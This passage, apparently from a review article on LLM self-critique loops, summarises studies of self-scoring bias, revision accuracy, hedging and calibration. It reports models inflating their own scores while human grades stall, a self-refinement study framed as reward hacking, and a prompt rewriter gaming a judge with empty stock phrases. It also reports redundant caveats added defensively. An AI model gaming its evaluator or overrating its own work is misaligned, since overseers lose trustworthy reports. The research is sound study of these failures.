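Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for its own text *i*, $\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}_i]$ is the score it would give on average, and $\theta_i$ is the text's true quality. A positive result means the model overrates its work.

Xu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024, all since replaced, on translation, writing with required concepts, and mathematics. The models revised their work for up to ten rounds in the main runs. Translation scores ranged from −25 to 0 (perfect). On a sample of Yoruba sentences that a graduate student also scored, the bias rose over ten rounds from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The translations did not measurably improve in accuracy, but they became more fluent and easier to understand, according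 to an automatic measure.

The growth in bias may come partly from the loop keeping a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. When scores are noisy, overestimated revisions are more likely to be kept than underestimated ones, so the scores become inflated even if the model has no preference for its own work. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes this effect in newer loops. Results from Xu and colleagues also fit this explanation. Mixtral's bias was 12.4 points for a single translation and 18.5 when it chose the best of 32 of its own translations, without revising any.

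But selection doesn't explain everything. Xu and colleagues also had three models paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases were less accurate, but the models rated them as improvements. A preference for their own style would explain this. Larger versions of Llama 2 were less biased in translation, and the largest version's bias levelled off after about five rounds.

### Essays that improved only according to the model

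*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with those of human graders. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as judge, giving scores and advice, and then as author, rewriting the essay. Three human graders scored each version on the same rubric. No grader saw two versions from the same run.

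With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. But in their control, a separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones. If a shared misreading were the whole problem, this judge should have overrated the essays too.

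The conversation history seems to have mattered more. Pan and colleagues let the judge and author each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them saw more history than when both saw one round. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap may have remained undetected, and it is unclear why matching histories would matter.

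Neither Pan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues counted hedges. Their results help explain how a model's scores can rise without a matching gain in quality, but not why the text becomes more cautious.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer experiments test parts of these explanations without repeating the essay experiment. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support for shared blind spots. It tested six small open models on questions about medical images, and on average they accepted 71% of wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even though they weren't told which model had produced the answer.

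In a five-round loop on these questions, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong when accepted. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Answering again without seeing the first answer usually did not help, because the model made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases.

Checking without seeing the answer worked better in mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B was trained on rewards from its own judgments. In three of five runs, the share of answers that its judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while true accuracy stayed near 24%. A separate model that solved each problem before seeing the answer accepted almost exactly as many answers as were correct. This method may have worked better here because the separate model could solve the problems, while the medical models could not reliably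 read the images.

The medical models accepted too much, and the code reviewers rejected too much. The wording of the request may explain part of this difference. A critic asked whether an answer is right can accept an error, while a critic asked for weaknesses can miss the same error and object to something else. Over repeated rounds of criticism and revision, the second failure would add caveats to the text and leave the original mistake in place.

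The evidence of shared blind spots is weaker for stronger models. In Song's later experiment, two sessions of the same Claude model both found 52% of the planted errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% when Claude was paired with a different model. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer of these texts.

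Current agents do not consistently favour their own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents each scored 117 papers that the three of them had written. Differences in strictness outweighed any preference for their own papers, and every agent, including Codex, received its lowest scores from Codex.

Sometimes a model can recognise an error but doesn't act on it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models on average failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when they came from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted them to correct it. This problem may matter less in a revision loop where the critic receives the draft as a text to review.

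A writer can also learn which wording a particular judge rewards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score made every explanation open with stock phrases full of terms the judge scored highly. The score rose, but the phrases added no meaning. Caveats could also raise the score without adding meaning if the critic rewards them.

### Do writers resist correct fixes?

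Criticism could also fail because the writer rejects good advice. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the program confirmed that a small edit would fix it without breaking another. The same model then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, while a model from a different family made the same decision without seeing that conversation.

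In a test on 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the model that wrote a draft rejected 15.3% of the correct edits to it, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so this test gives no sign that models defend their own drafts. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it cited a flaw in the edit, not a preference for the original.

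Guey and Bougault say that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison models differed greatly in strictness, with rejection rates from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged. An unusually strict comparison model could hide some of the author's resistance, so the upper end of the interval may not reliably set a tighter limit on how much authors resist.

If the result holds for longer texts, the main obstacle is probably that the critic misses the real error or doesn't give the writer what it needs to fix it, rather than that the writer resists changing its draft. But the test used tiny edits and older models than the ones that now write defensively. Revising an argument leaves far more room for disagreement than adding a missing word.

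### What remains conjecture

One popular explanation is that models learn to give in to criticism during training from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like answers that accept criticism, a model might learn to concede even when the criticism is wrong. This is plausible, but none of the experiments compares a model before and after such training.

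The existing results fit the idea only loosely. Models kept most of the claims that users disputed, so they don't give in to every objection. Guey and Bougault offered only correct edits in their main test, so a model that accepted every suggestion would have looked like a good editor. Adding wrong edits would show whether models accept corrections on their merits.

GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 responded very differently to the same revision procedure, which suggests that a model's response to criticism depends on how its developers built it. The difference could come from human feedback, the training texts or something else. Liao and colleagues state that they can't tell which aspects of training lead to defensive writing.

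Training could also explain why critics find so many faults. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that was at first rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made. It learned to produce too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. It is unknown whether commercial models became overly critical in the same way.

It is also unclear how much each mechanism contributes. A direct test would run the same loop with and without letting the critic report no faults, and with and without giving the writer sources. If caveats became less common mainly when the critic could report no faults, the demand for faults would be the main cause. If they became less common mainly when the writer had sources, the lack of evidence would matter more.

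## Does accuracy improve, and are the added caveats warranted?

Accuracy improves most reliably when the critic gives the writer information it lacked, such as which requirement an answer fails to meet. Otherwise, revision corrects some answers and makes others wrong, and a model whose first answers were mostly right can easily become less accurate overall. Whether the added caution is warranted is a separate question, because revision can make a text fit its evidence better without changing any facts in it. Two people who checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full research papers judged most of the changes to claims warranted and most of the added qualifications redundant.

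### Asking a model to reconsider

The simplest test is to have a model revise an answer without giving it new information. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this with 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

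Zhang tested whether the wording of the request matters by having 11 models revise the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five instructions. A neutral one told the model to double-check its answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model harder to keep its answer, and two pushed it to change the answer if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Stronger pushes to change increased the number of correct answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected. A critic that always finds a weakness puts similar pressure on a writer to make changes.

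The net change in accuracy hides how much revision does in both directions:

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | −1.1 |

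If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with more than eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when initial accuracy is *a* = *r*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers repaired and *s* is the share of right answers spoiled. This break-even point is 86.5% for this model, which started at 89.3%. The higher a model's initial accuracy, the lower *s* must be relative to *r* to avoid a loss.

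The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B may be partly an artefact. A starting score of 17.4% is very low for this model on school mathematics, and Zhang shows that length limits and the rules for extracting answers can change the counts. The second pass may have recovered some answers that the first had cut off or put in the wrong format.

These results apply only loosely to reports and papers, because a model revising a report can add caveats without changing any claims, an option it doesn't have when it can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer. Zhang also didn't test any commercial frontier models.

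### Telling the model what is missing

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, tested longer answers as well. Their 1,000 problems include essay questions from South Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam and difficult mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 decides that it meets all of them. Over five turns, the models either revised without feedback or received feedback on the items that their previous answer had failed. This is the percentage of answers that passed:

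| Model | First answer | Turn 5, no feedback | Turn 5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points overall without feedback, although in law Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

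The feedback column shows what a model can do with nearly perfect criticism, which a real critic can't provide, because the feedback comes from the same checklist that determines the score. Models also drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist item may reveal part of the solution.

Two further tests help separate finding a fault from fixing it. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist instead of feedback on its answer, 75.8% of its answers passed by the fifth turn. Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.7% to 48.2% in the same test. When models received feedback on only half the items, they fixed most of the faults the feedback covered but still struggled with the others. The models could evidently make many of the corrections but could not identify which ones were needed.

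These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may find more of their own faults. But the gap between the two columns is too large for a moderate improvement to close.

### A second model as supervisor

An ordinary loop has no checklist of correct answers, but the critic may be a better model than the writer. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026), a supervising model marked each step of a writer's solution as correct, partly correct or wrong and suggested fixes. The writer then tried again, for up to four rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. "Effort" is the model's setting for how much to reason.

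| Test | Supervisor → writer | Supervisor alone | Writer alone | Round 1 | Best round | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-5.4, high effort → low effort | 92.8 | 92.8 | 87.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Science | GLM-5.1 → Nemotron-3-Super | 86.2 | 79.2 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Science | Gemma 4 31B → GPT-OSS-20B | 84.3 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B → GPT-OSS-20B | 80.1 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
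| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 Nano, high effort → low effort | 26.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics | GLM-5.1 → Nemotron-3-Super | 92.7 | 90.2 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B → GPT-OSS-20B | 89.2 | 11.7 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B → GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 11.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

In six of the eight pairs, the best round was more accurate than the writer working alone. But someone without an answer key would not know which round was best, and after round four only five pairs were still ahead. All four science pairs were less accurate after one round of criticism than the writer had been alone. Counting three more pairs that wrote code, nine of the 11 lost accuracy from one round to the next at least once.

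The three science gains are only 0.7 to 2.1 points and come from single runs, so they could be chance. The mathematics gains are far too large to be chance, but the largest probably has little to do with criticism. GPT-5.4 Nano reached 88.9% without a supervisor when Chen took the most common of five answers. Majority voting would be very unlikely to produce that score if the model's starting score of 26.7% reflected its true accuracy, so the starting score probably understates what the model could do.

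Chen argues that criticism helps most when the supervisor is much better than the writer, and reports a correlation of 0.90 between the gap between them and the writer's gain. For the eight pairs in the table, the correlation is only about 0.6, mainly because GPT-5.4 Nano gained the most with a supervisor that scored no higher than it did. The argument fits better for the two pairs in which GPT-OSS-20B did mathematics, where the supervisors scored at least 66 points higher than the writer and the writer's score rose by more than 50 points.

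Accuracy also seems to depend on what the supervisor comments on. In Chen's comparison using GPT-5.4 models, the writer got 94.9% of the science questions and 90.0% of the mathematics problems right when the supervisor commented on each step, but 86.4% and 80.0% when it commented only on the final answer. In one example, a supervisor commenting on each step pointed out that the writer had counted a boundary case twice in step five, and the writer fixed that step and kept the rest. When the supervisor said only that the answer was wrong, the writer abandoned a sound method and made a new mistake.

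On code, in all three pairs for which Chen gives the writer's own score, the writer solved 70% to 79% of the problems alone but at most 41% with a supervisor. Chen attributes this to the supervisor's inability to run the programs, since many programming errors appear only then. That would explain why the supervisor's comments didn't help, but it hardly explains Nemotron-3-Super's fall from 78.9% to 15.4%. The revisions must also have broken working programs, or working programs were not read correctly in scoring.

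### What the critic has to know

The clearest difference between the successful and unsuccessful cases is whether the critic has information or skill that the writer lacks. In RefineBench, the checklist supplied the missing information. In two of Chen's mathematics pairs, the supervisor could solve problems that the writer could not. A writer told only to reconsider its own answer has no such help, and in Zhang's experiment the result depended on how many right answers the writer changed to wrong ones.

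The rule has exceptions in both directions. In the twelve-turn runs of Javaji and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved many more mathematics problems when told to elaborate on each step, although it received no new information. Longer reasoning can help a model work out something it missed at first, which is more plausible for a calculation than for a missing fact. In the other direction, Nemotron-3-Super did worse with help from GLM-5.1, even though GLM-5.1 outscored it on both reasoning tests. A better-informed critic still has to identify the real error, and the writer has to fix it without introducing new ones.

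A model's first answer also gives some indication of whether to revise it. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide this from features such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B was right 80.8% of the time without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the classifier decided. But on Corr2Cause, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B kept accuracy at the original 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions it had not seen.

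Gains on tests with an answer key are weak evidence of what happens in a loop where the writer and critic have only the draft. In the application essays described earlier, GPT-3.5 kept giving its own revisions higher scores while human raters' scores stalled.

### Checking the caution against the full papers

Factual accuracy alone doesn't show whether added caveats are warranted. The laptop reports stated nearly every specification correctly before and after revision, so the extra hedges could not have improved their factual accuracy much. The hedges might still have brought claims about causes or strategy closer to what the evidence supports.

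Liao and colleagues tested this for GPT-6-astra's rewrites of research paragraphs. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from the original paragraphs without knowing which model had rewritten them or what the prompt was. All the rewrites came from the request to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The sample contained all 46 claims that the labelling model had marked as retracted, plus 12 that GPT-6-astra had kept or softened. For each claim, the students decided whether the paper supported it as stated and whether changing it was justified.

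Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The verdict depended heavily on the kind of claim:

| What both students thought of the original claim | Claims changed | Both: change warranted | Both: change unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| An explanation that the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |
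| Supported as stated | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The students did not agree on how to classify the other nine changed claims.

One warranted change was GPT-6-astra's retraction, quoted earlier, of an explanation based on shorter inputs. The paper's results could not support that explanation because they did not separate input length from the other differences between its datasets. GPT-6-astra also added an unnecessary caveat about summaries from the journal *eLife*, writing that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability measurements had already shown that these summaries simplified the research more.

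Most of the added qualifications that the students checked were redundant. They judged 60 sentences that the labelling model had marked as ungrounded, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. GPT-6-astra wrote 36 of the 60 sentences, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 12 each. A redundant qualification was not false, but it told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

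The 16 warranted sentences also show a limit of the ungrounded label. In about a quarter of cases, the model had added a caveat that someone who knew the whole paper thought worth mentioning.

### Correction and defence in the same rewrite

If GPT-6-astra were only correcting overclaiming, it would withdraw claims that go beyond the evidence and leave the others alone. The retractions fit this pattern well. The students agreed on 18 retractions, none of which withdrew a claim that both had found supported. They judged 13 of the 18 warranted and one unnecessary.

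The redundant qualifications need another explanation. Repeating a limit already stated corrects nothing, but it makes a paragraph harder for a reviewer to attack. GPT-6-astra added almost no qualifications when asked only to polish the same paragraphs, and added the most when the prompt mentioned a reviewer's concerns. The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different changes. The model corrects some claims and then adds unnecessary caveats around them.

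It is less clear how well GPT-6-astra can tell an overstated claim from a supported one. It saw a single paragraph, so it could not check claims against the rest of the paper. A model that questioned every causal explanation would often be right, since authors often don't test their explanations of results, but it would also make mistakes like the one about *eLife*. The sample consists mostly of claims that the labelling model had marked as retracted, so it can't show how often GPT-6-astra leaves supported claims alone.

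The sample also covers only single rewrites, so the students did not check any text from the review chains. GPT-6-astra retracted far more of the authors' claims after actual review comments than under the prompt used here. If it retracts the most obviously overstated claims first, a larger share of the additional retractions could be mistakes.

For now, people have to check whether claims are overstated. Liao and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge this, using a summary of each paper's methods and results. Two other doctoral students reviewed a sample of its verdicts from the same summaries. Both agreed with the model on nine of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted, so Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A critic that made the same mistakes would tell a writer to weaken claims unnecessarily.

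### The same facts with different confidence

Calibration gives a more exact way to describe how caution can help or harm when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a report makes ten claims, eight of them true. A plain statement expresses 100% confidence, "probably" 80% and "possibly" 50%. A standard measure, the expected calibration error, groups the claims by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share that are true:

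$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of claims, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in group *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of those that are true, and conf(*b*) is their stated confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

A second measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim sounds more confident than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the wording doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

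| Wording of the ten claims | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All stated plainly | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "Probably" on all ten | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "Possibly" on all ten | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Possibly" on both false claims and two true ones | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| "Possibly" on four true claims | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. The last two versions each contain four hedges, but in one they are on the false claims and in the other on true ones. Putting "probably" on every claim gives a calibration error of zero, the best a writer can do by hedging everything in response to criticism, but it doesn't help the reader decide which claims to check.

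### What self-criticism does to stated confidence

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticism makes models' stated confidence percentages more reliable. Four models answered questions, gave their confidence, and then reviewed their own reasoning and confidence five times. Accuracy did not noticeably improve. On factual questions, the average calibration error rose and AUROC fell, while both measures improved slightly in mathematics.

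Llama became less confident over the rounds and Qwen became more confident, whatever the questions were. Confidence changed much less in two models trained for longer reasoning. If a model's confidence moves the same way on every kind of question, the change probably reflects a general tendency more than flaws found in particular answers.

Zong and colleagues also trained models on criticism from GPT-4o, which assessed a model's stated confidence after comparing its reasoning with a reference solution. These are the calibration errors of two small models for their confidence in their answers:

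| Model | Questions | Before | After self-criticism | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual, one step | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual, several steps | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Factual, one step | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Factual, several steps | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
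| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |

Self-criticism increased the error in all six rows, though often by very little, so the slight improvement in mathematics was not universal. Training on the informed criticism reduced the error on both kinds of multi-step reasoning question. Here, too, the useful critic had information the writer lacked, but training and prompting differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reference solutions contributed.

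Most of these models are small, and all are now old. A model's stated confidence can also change independently of the hedging in its prose. For example, a model could add "may" throughout a text and still report 90% confidence.

### Making a claim less specific

A model can also replace a doubtful claim with a less specific one that is better supported. In the first draft of the library example, the writer claims that the longer hours probably drew in people who work during the day. The writer could replace this with "More people visited in the evening", which follows from the notes and needs no caveat.

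Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this *selective abstraction*. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into short claims that each state one fact.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and scores those too.
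4. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a new text.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same kind a claim could describe. If *N* is the number of people in the Wikidata database and *N*<sub>c</sub> the number who fit claim *c*, the information in the claim is

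$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log N_c}{\log N}$$

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Changing "born in London" to "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

Goren and colleagues then checked each claim against Wikipedia with another model. A claim counts as an error if Wikipedia contradicts it or the model finds no support for it. Two of their examples show what greater reliability costs:

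| Answer | Confidence threshold | Errors | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ice Bucket Challenge, by Qwen3-30B | None | 54.7% | 100% |
| | 90 | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| | 95 | 25.8% | 49.4% |
| The Marburg virus outbreak of 1967, by GPT-OSS-120B | None | 25.9% | 100% |
| | 90 | 13.7% | 83.3% |

The models' confidence ratings were useful but badly calibrated. Raising the threshold removed many errors, but about a quarter of the claims in the strictest Ice Bucket answer still lacked support, even though the model had rated its confidence in them at more than 95%. That answer also became very vague in places, with statements such as "Oprah participated in an event".

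Across five models and two sets of questions, abstraction, which handles each claim separately, gave a better balance between errors and information than deleting doubtful claims did. It also did better than asking the model to revise its answer by removing uncertain claims or making them less specific. On biographies, one self-revision left an error rate 11 percentage points higher than abstraction did at the same level of information. The gap was 20 points after two self-revisions and 19 after four. On questions about other subjects, it was 4 points after one self-revision and 18 after either two or four. Relative to abstraction, repeated self-revision therefore traded detail for reliability less effectively than a single revision did.

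Abstraction lowers the error rate because vaguer statements claim less and are easier to support. It doesn't give the model any new facts. The measure of information is also approximate, since it came within 0.05 of a separate estimate based on web research in only about half of the cases. But people and models generally preferred the abstracted answers to ordinary ones, although how strongly depended on which model had written the answers.

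## How quickly does the drift set in, and does it stop?

Most of the change comes in the first revision. Later edits are usually smaller, and some measures of style level off within two or three rounds. But a text can settle while it still has many unnecessary qualifications, and some loops never settle. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its own instructions 101 times without declaring them finished.

### Ten revisions of the same abstract

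*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, from July 2026, has the most detailed record of how fast edits shrink. In it, GPT-5.5 revised the abstracts of 50 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. Each time, it received the paper's title, the current version of the abstract and the same request to improve the writing without changing the content.

The experimenters measured each revision by its normalized edit distance. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, usually of single characters, that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common):

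$$\Delta_t = \frac{D_t}{\max(L_t,\, L_{t+1})}$$

Here $L_t$ is the length of the abstract after *t* revisions, and $D_t$ is the edit distance between that version and the next. For example, turning "The longer hours helped" into "The longer hours may have helped" takes nine insertions, counting spaces. Dividing by the new sentence's 32 characters gives a distance of 9/32, or 0.28.

The average distance fell along a curve of this form:

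$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c$$

The fitted values are *A* = 0.0585, *k* = 0.923 and *c* = 0.0070. *A* is the part of the first revision that fades away, *k* is how fast it fades, and *c* is a floor of small edits that continue in every round. The part above the floor halves after *h* rounds, where

$$e^{-kh} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{k} = \frac{0.693}{0.923} \approx 0.75$$

The curve gives these distances:

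| Revision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Part above the floor | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The fit is close (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three free parameters can easily fit ten averages, so other formulas might fit equally well. The rapid decline itself is clear, and it also appeared in 15 abstracts from 2020.

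GPT-5.5 sometimes resumed editing an abstract after returning it unchanged. It returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged at least once, but only 28 in the last round, so it had started editing 19 of them again. With the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words) set to zero, it returned all 50 unchanged at least once and edited only four in the last round.

### Why abstracts settle so easily

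The abstracts settled partly because the prompt included instructions to be concise, to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, and to avoid needless paraphrasing. GPT-5.5 also had no separate critic demanding changes. The result is consistent with the polishing chains that Liao and colleagues ran, in which three rounds added almost no qualifications, but it doesn't show what happens when a critic lists new weaknesses in every round.

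The evidence that the abstracts improved is thin. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and preferred the tenth revision every time. On a scale from 1 to 5, its marks for scientific style averaged 3.5 for the originals, 4.1 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. The last nine revisions together raised the average more than the first did, although GPT-5.5 did most of its editing in the first. A few late edits may have mattered a lot, or Gemini may have favoured the version it read last. No human compared the versions, and nobody counted the hedges in them.

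Edit distance is also a poor detector of hedging. Inserting "may have" into a 1,500-character abstract gives a distance of about 0.006, below the floor of the fitted curve, so a loop could add a hedge in every round and still appear to have settled.

Length can also keep drifting after a text appears to have settled. The experimenters considered an abstract settled when two revisions in a row each had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met this standard, after two or three revisions on average. But a text that grew by 2% in each of ten rounds would also meet it, and would end up 22% longer.

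### Accuracy with a trained critic

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, tested a loop with a separate critic on detecting sarcasm in social media posts with pictures, a task with right answers. A small model wrote an analysis and a verdict, a second one criticised the analysis, and the first then wrote a new analysis from scratch. The critic's training had rewarded comments that led to a corrected verdict and penalised those that led to a new mistake.

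On 2,409 posts, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.0% after one revision, then was 84.1%, 83.8%, 84.1% and 84.2% after the next four. The first revision therefore accounted for 1.5 of the 1.7 percentage points gained, and the later results differ from one another by at most about ten posts.

The critic mattered here, since accuracy fell to 79.0% when the same model revised its analysis without criticism. But on another set of posts, from Reddit, one round of criticism lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%, mainly because the model called too many sincere posts sarcastic.

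Caveats are unlikely to build up in this loop, because the writer starts again each time instead of adding to its draft. The new analyses were about as long as the old ones.

### Marks from a reviewer that shares the writer's model

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse survey and population data, write economics papers and review them. A human chose each research question and decided whether to approve the finished paper. The reviewer's average marks for 12 papers, out of 10, were:

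| Criterion | First draft | Second draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Clarity | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Support for causal claims | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

About three quarters of the overall gain came with the first revision. The novelty score barely moved, which makes sense because the research question stayed the same. That stability suggests that the reviewer was not just raising every mark.

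The overall mark is harder to trust. It rose by 1.5 points, while the average of the five other marks rose by 1.0. In the second draft, it was higher than any of the other five. The reviewer may have given credit for the revision itself, and no human marked the papers.

The reviewer's most common requests all required adding text. In the first round, it asked for more robustness checks (tests of whether a result survives a different analysis) in 10 of the 12 papers, a clearer discussion of the research design in eight and better descriptions of the variables in seven. One paper grew 31% over three revisions, from 5,563 to 7,282 words. Some of that growth isn't drift, because Claude ran new analyses and reported their results.

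### Models that decide for themselves when to stop

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models decide when to stop revising. Six models, all since replaced, wrote and revised their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They started without a system prompt, tried out each new version in test conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that they were finished. Depending on the run, the goal was a better version of the model, a happier one, or whatever the model liked. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

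In this table, overlap is the number of distinct words that two successive versions share, divided by the number of distinct words in either:

| Model | Runs it ended itself | Length of the instructions | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Soon stable | Too few versions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Soon stable | Too few versions |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | Grew, mainly when told to improve | Above 0.9 when told to improve |
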